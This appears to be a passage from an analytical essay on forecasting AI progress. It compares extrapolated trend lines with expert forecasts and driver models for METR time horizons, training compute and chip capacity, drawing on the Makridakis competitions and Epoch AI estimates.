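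The best-known comparisons of simple and complex forecasts are the competitions organised by Spyros Makridakis. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) reports that a simple procedure called the theta method did best in the third competition, which used 3,003 mostly economic and business series. The fourth used 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, had an average percentage error of 11.4%, compared with 12.6% for a simple average of three exponential smoothing methods. All six pure machine-learning entries did worse than this simple average.

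Complex methods did much better in the fifth competition, which used 42,840 related series of Walmart sales. The winning machine-learning entry beat the best simple benchmark by about 22%. That entry could learn patterns common to thousands of products, whereas a forecaster with 18 ECI records has no comparable data.

The winning methods may not suit AI either. The theta method is equivalent to exponential smoothing plus half the slope of a fitted straight line. On the noiseless invented index, it forecasts 143.6 for the end of year five, which is too low even if growth returns to its old rate. Halving the slope, like heavy damping, would have badly underestimated a frontier that has kept rising.

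### Averaging instead of choosing

If backtests cannot identify the best model, a forecaster can combine several. For *K* forecasts $\hat y_k$ with average $\bar y$, and an outcome *y*,

$$(\bar y - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\hat y_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\hat y_k - \bar y)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast is therefore the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, so it can never exceed the average squared error. Averaging helps most when the forecasts disagree and lie on both sides of the outcome.

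The forecasts from the five ECI trend shapes average 169.2 for late November, 3.8 points below the record of 173. The kink and the quadratic each missed by less, but the average's miss is smaller than the root mean square miss of the five, which is 5.0. Four of the five forecasts were too low, so averaging could not remove most of the error. On the invented index, the average of the full line and the short line has an RMSE of 1.3 in the steady period, 0.1 points higher than the full line alone, and 3.5 from the break onwards, 0.6 points lower than the full line.

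Unequal weights could do better if the forecaster knew how accurate each model was. Stacking estimates the weights from held-out data. If model *k* assigns a probability density $p_k(y_i)$ to an observation it has not seen, stacking chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_i \ln\Big(\sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_i)\Big)$$

Korenblit used this kind of calculation to weight the kinked trend and the straight line. But the held-out data have to resemble the forecasting task, and weights learned only from data after the 2024 break would favour the models that adapt fastest. With a dozen or so test periods, equal weights are hard to improve on reliably.

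Combining models should also widen the interval, because the variance of the combination is the average variance of the models plus the variance between their central forecasts. For January 2027, the kink gives an ECI of 171.8 and the quadratic gives 176.9. If each had a 90% interval 10 points wide, an equal mixture would have an interval about 13 points wide. At longer lead times, the gap between the curves grows and eventually accounts for most of the width.

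### Trend lines against human forecasters

People can use information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as spending plans or news about unreleased models. A survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows a direct comparison between human forecasts and fitted curves. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

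| Forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| General public, median | 3 hours | 8.4 months |
| AI experts, median | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), median | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Trend line from 1.5 hours | 6.4 hours | 4 months |

The experts and superforecasters predicted growth at almost exactly METR's original seven-month doubling time, even though growth had been faster since 2024. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That passed the public's median forecast for December and came within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

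The trend line was also too low, predicting only 1.7 hours for 8 May. But its forecast for December looks much closer than the medians. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from May, as it had recently, it passed 3.5 hours before the end of that month.

The longer forecasts differ even more. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. A horizon that starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every four months reaches eight hours in February 2027, and even one that doubles only every seven months reaches it in September 2027. The respondents must have expected a marked slowdown or doubted that METR would measure such a model. The second explanation is plausible because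 METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, and it had published no horizon for several recent releases.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports the same error by a forecaster who knew the trend. In early 2026 the forecaster started from a 50% horizon of about five hours. The 2019 to 2025 trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster raised this to a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40, because recent growth might be faster. Soon afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. A four-month doubling time from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 would have given nearly 50 hours for December, above the forecaster's 80th percentile.

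Subject knowledge may not help much either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. The questions also covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics, so the result is only weak evidence about AI forecasts.

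The evidence for the trend line's advantage so far comes from one measure during a period of rapid growth. Naam found slower growth on OpenAI's internal research tasks, so a forecaster who expected less progress than the METR trend could be wrong about METR's tasks but more accurate about everyday research.

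## Training compute: a series that has broken several times

Training compute offers a longer test of trend forecasting than benchmarks or time horizons. The data go back to the 1950s, and researchers have published growth rates and extrapolated them since 2018. The published rates range from 1.5-fold to more than 11-fold a year, partly because the slope really changed and partly because researchers made different decisions about which models to count.

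### Published growth rates

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Their series ended in late 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected data on more than a hundred milestone models from 1952 onwards and described three periods. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the historical pace of improvement in computer chips. With the arrival of deep learning, the doubling time fell to six months. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the time. Compute in that group doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

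| Published | Models counted | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest training runs | 2012–2017 | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Milestone models | Before 2010 | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Very large models | 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
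| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at the time | 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | The same, without AlphaGo | After 2018 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

In 2024 Epoch AI tripled the number of compute estimates and redefined the frontier as models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. This definition is looser than counting only record-setting models, and it makes single outliers matter less. Epoch notes that it also gives noticeably faster growth than the old definition. A forecaster who wanted the growth rate of the biggest models could therefore have taken 2.3-fold a year from the 2022 paper or 4.2-fold a year from the 2024 one, though the two papers cover largely the same years.

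### Carrying the 2018 trend to 2025

A forecaster in 2018 could have extended OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, to February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. At one doubling every 3.4 months, training compute would double 25.9 times in those 88 months, growing by a factor of 62 million. If AlphaGo Zero used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the forecast for February 2025 is 1.9 × 10³¹ FLOP. (OpenAI's own estimate for AlphaGo Zero was about half the figure used here, which would not change the conclusions.)

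Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast was about 40,000 times too high. Between the two models, compute doubled about every eight months. The forecast was also physically impossible. By early 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. If they all worked on a single training run at 35% of their peak speed, the forecast 1.9 × 10³¹ operations would take about a century.

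Most of the error comes from the slope, but some comes from the starting point. Even with growth of 4.2-fold a year, Epoch's estimate for the ten largest models after 2018, a forecast from the same starting point would have reached 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 24 times too high. AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend, so a forecast that starts from it stays too high. It probably also steepened OpenAI's slope, because it came at the end of the series.

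Starting from a more typical model gives a much better forecast. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, was trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier. Growth of 4- to 5-fold a year from GPT-3 gives 2.1 × 10²⁶ to 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, a range that includes Grok 3's training compute.

### Testing the compute series for breaks

Epoch AI fitted four shapes to the logarithm of compute: a straight line, two lines joined at a kink, two lines that need not meet, and a hyperbola. For the two shapes with a break, it chose the break date with the lowest BIC that left at least ten models on each side. It also computed cross-validated errors and repeated every fit on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. The BIC values were as follows (lower is better).

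| Models | Straight line | Kink | Separate lines | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 1,351.9 | 1,358.1 | 1,361.3 | 1,354.5 |
| Ten largest at the time | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 276.1 |
| The same, without AlphaGo | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 261.6 |

For notable models in general, the straight line is better supported, but the kink had the better BIC in 42% of the resampled data sets. That share is probably too high, because resampling repeats some models and drops others, which can make a chance cluster look like firm evidence. Epoch still concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

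The kinked fit also shows how uncertain a forecast can become when a break falls near the end of a series. The 90% interval for its latest slope runs from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year. The interval for the break date extends to October 2023, seven months before the data end. A line through ten or so models released within a few months can have almost any slope. Requiring a minimum number of points per segment therefore gives little protection when those points span so short a time.

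The trend for the ten largest models is different, with strong evidence of a slowdown around 2018. The size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Growth after the kink is 3.3-fold a year with these two models and 4.2-fold without them. Separate lines fit better than a kink by BIC when the two are included, but the kink fits better when they are excluded. Five years ahead, the two growth rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 3.

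Epoch offers a tentative explanation. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain.

Growth in the training compute of language models also slowed. Compute for notable models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, but growth for the ten largest slowed to about 5-fold a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Anyone who extended the earlier rate would have mistaken catch-up growth for growth at the frontier. Anthropic's recent gains also partly reflect catching up with its rivals.

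The tests sometimes disagree. For Google DeepMind's largest models, two separate lines scored 34 points better than one on the BIC but had a higher cross-validated error, 1.50 against 1.37. Epoch kept the single line, which was sensible for forecasting because a break that does not help predict left-out models is a poor basis for predicting future ones.

Epoch also projected forward from GPT-3 to the largest models of March and December 2023, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Growth of 4- to 5-fold a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which Epoch estimates used 2 × 10²⁵, and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, which it estimates used 5 × 10²⁵. However, these growth rates came from data up to 2024. When Epoch used only models released before GPT-3, it found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the ten largest. Those rates give 0.8 to 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and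 for Grok 3 the higher projection is nearly 40 times the lower one. The actual values lie inside both ranges, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have known that they would fall near the middle.

### A projection that expected growth to slow

In 2022 Epoch AI projected training compute by assuming that the fast growth of the deep-learning era would gradually slow to the older pace of Moore's law, rather than by extending a single fitted curve. It expected the slowdown because, as Carey (2018) and Lohn and Musser (2022) had pointed out, compute cannot outgrow Moore's law by a wide margin for long without spending on it growing far faster than the economy.

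The projected growth rate is a weighted geometric mean of the two historical ones:

$$g^*(t) = g_{\text{fast}}^{\,w(t)}\; g_{\text{Moore}}^{\,1-w(t)}, \qquad w(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-2022)^2}{2(R-2022)^2}\right)$$

Here *R* is the "reversion date", when growth is meant to be about halfway back to the old rate, though the formula gives a weight of 0.61 at that date and reaches one half about 18% later. At *R*, growth has slowed from 4-fold to about 2.4-fold a year.

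Epoch derived three scenarios for *R* from how fast computation would get cheaper. The fast trend could last another 8 years if the cost took 12 years to fall tenfold, 12 years if it took 7, and 18 years if it took 4. The last two durations include extra time from specialised chips. Epoch weighted the scenarios 75%, 20% and 5%. It simulated 10,000 paths, drawing a reversion date for each and drawing the two growth rates by resampling the historical data.

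This is an unusual prior on future change. It allows a single gradual break, fixes the break's direction in advance, and takes the new slope from an earlier regime. The models of future breaks described earlier leave at least some of these choices open.

The projection for the largest model in 2025 had a median of 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a range from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 3 used about six times the median and three times the upper limit. At 4-fold growth a year, it arrived about 15 months ahead of the median path. In July 2025, xAI's next model, Grok 4, roughly matched the projection's lower limit for 2030, which was 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

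The assumed slowdown explains little of this miss, because even a reversion after 8 years would make growth in 2025 only about 8% lower on a logarithmic scale. The starting level seems to have mattered more. Working back from the 2025 median at 4-fold growth a year gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the start of 2022, while the trend from GPT-3 gives two to three times as much. The simulations varied the growth rates and the reversion date but apparently left out the scatter of individual record models around the trend, which made the range too narrow.

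The reversion has not yet been tested. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030, near the projection's upper limit of 3.0 × 10²⁹. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 3.1 × 10²⁸, below the median of 4.7 × 10²⁸.

### Why the series is hard to extend

In July 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The largest run it knew of was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used barely more compute than Grok 3 had five months earlier, although the trend implied almost a doubling in that time. For a year after Grok 4, the trend implied a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

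A shortage of hardware does not explain the gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from electric power that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. At 35% of peak speed, these could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, ten times as many as Grok 4's training needed. Either developers have kept larger runs secret or they have used their chips for something else.

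Training compute is hard to estimate partly because companies keep the details secret. Even total capacity is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google does not say how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its own products. An estimate for a single training run also requires the number of chips used, how long the run lasted and the share of peak speed the chips reached.

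The newest model is also no longer necessarily the largest. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A frontier series of compute records leaves out GPT-5, even though it was the stronger model. A gap in that series can therefore result from slower investment, missing data or better use of compute, and fitting a spline cannot show which.

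Developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, experiments that never become a product, and inference (running finished models). The balance differs between companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of it, down from at most 44%, and free access to Claude took at most another 7%, so Anthropic's spending has not simply moved from research to customers. The remaining 66% or more went to training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude, but the company does not disclose the split.

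### Spending and chips in autumn 2026

With few new estimates for individual training runs, Epoch AI has turned to company spending and chip sales. Its *Publications* page reported on 18 November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year, and $433 million in all of 2023. These figures are in dollars, so the amount of computation grew faster than spending if chips gave more operations per dollar.

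Worldwide capacity is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024 (2.5-fold growth a year), after a surge in 2023. Single quarters can deviate widely from this trend. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed for Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cite this as one of the factors that sustained total growth.

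Forecasters can easily confuse quarterly additions of chips with the total stock. The 17.1 million H100 equivalents come from an estimate that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth must approach 2.5-fold too, because new chips eventually make up most of the total. The stock's growth may already have slowed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that peak 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. That is a somewhat different measure from H100 equivalents, so part of the apparent slowdown may come from the units.

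The 4.6-fold figure shows how much the choice of unit can matter. It is the estimated growth, over the year to the second quarter of 2026, in the number of requests from AI agents that all chips together could serve. That number depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on raw speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, explains why growth should slow. By Epoch's model, moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised capacity per chip eightfold, but moving to the VR200 will raise it only about 2.2-fold. The report also describes a test on one model, Kimi K3, in which the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput.

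Training runs cannot outgrow total capacity forever. If the largest run grows 5-fold a year and newly sold capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. The calculation for OpenAI shows that there is still room for this, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Still, the chip series gives a reason to expect a slowdown in training compute that does not appear in the training-run series.

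### Modelling the drivers

A forecaster can use such information by modelling what drives a trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this for METR's time horizon. Their model begins with two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is the training compute, and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, defined so that doubling *A* has the same effect as doubling *C*. *E* is the compute used for experiments. The second equation comes from growth economics. More experiments speed up algorithmic progress, while a positive β makes each further percentage gain harder to find.

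Write *g* for the yearly growth of a quantity's logarithm. The first equation then gives

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that $g_A$ is proportional to $E^\lambda/A^\beta$. If *E* grows steadily, $g_A$ settles at the rate where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which means $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$. Finally, if training and experiments keep fixed shares of total research compute, both grow at its rate $g_R$, and

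$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R$$

As long as γ is constant, growth in the time horizon is thus proportional to growth in compute, so if compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant from the steady growth of both series between 2019 and 2025.

To check this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in compute but use the same algorithms. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. When time horizon was compared with compute on logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for the balance between model size and training data. The slope was about 0.45. With an outside estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, the formula gives a ratio of 0.89 between the two growth rates, close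 to the ratio of about 1 in OpenAI's actual data. But the lines flattened somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the evidence as decisive.

For the forecast, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 and assumed growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Under these assumptions, compute follows its old trend until about 2028, then slows. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is about seven years.

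The delays grow because each doubling that remains when the slowdown begins takes longer. The 80% time horizon is about two doublings behind the 50% one, and those two doublings add three years to the delay, so each must take about 25 months instead of 7. Distant milestones are delayed most, and by even more if γ falls as compute increases. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

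The result is sensitive to the starting trend, METR's original seven-month doubling time, which is too slow for the period since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and reaching a month of work, or about 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, that happens around May 2027, before the projected slowdown. The same calculation from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours gives spring 2028, so most of the seven-year delay would disappear.

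The 2024 break is also hard to reconcile with the model. If growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute, compute growth should have risen by 40% to 100% as well, but the available series show no such rise. Chip sales grew more slowly after 2023, and Epoch finds that training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2020. Something other than the quantity of compute must have changed, such as how well developers used it.

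Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix does not cover AI systems that do research, although METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to them.

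### Straight lines against driver models

Joel Becker, one of the model's creators, defends the simpler method. *Straight lines on graphs*, which he wrote as joelbkr, says that most people, himself included, initially distrust extrapolated lines and change their minds only after the lines have repeatedly proved more accurate than their own guesses. He now thinks AI may reach remarkable milestones before a compute slowdown matters. He also concedes that his model may underestimate progress, since some algorithmic gains do not depend on compute and AI labour could more than make up for a shortage of chips.

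Computer chips are the usual precedent. Moore's law held for decades even though investment fluctuated and the engineering became harder. A forecaster who corrected the trend line for each expected obstacle would probably have done worse than one who simply extended it. One explanation is that opposing forces tend to cancel out. For example, new ideas get harder to find, but better chips help engineers design the next generation of chips. Small changes in any single driver then make little difference to the overall trend.

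But if a collapse in investment would break a trend, a moderate fall should at least bend it. Past data seldom show by how much, because the drivers of a trend usually grow exponentially too. For that reason, a formula based on cumulative production did only slightly better than one based on the date in the study of 62 technologies. OpenAI's compute and METR's time horizons from 2019 to 2025 are also nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so a model that includes compute fits the time horizons no better than one that uses only the date.

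The record on compute is mixed. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4- to 5-fold growth a year came within about a factor of 2 of Grok 3, while Epoch's more elaborate projection was six times too low. But Carey's argument about spending correctly implied that the 3.4-month doubling trend could not last, and extrapolating that trend would soon have been wrong by a factor of tens of thousands. Knowing what drives compute growth helped most when continuing the trend would have required nearly impossible spending.

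It can also help over the next year or two, because companies order chips well ahead. Anthropic links its current revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives. That is 2.6 times Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. If spending grows 4-fold a year, it would reach that level in about eight months, so the trend can continue beyond spring 2027 only if other contracts, existing or new, add to those five.
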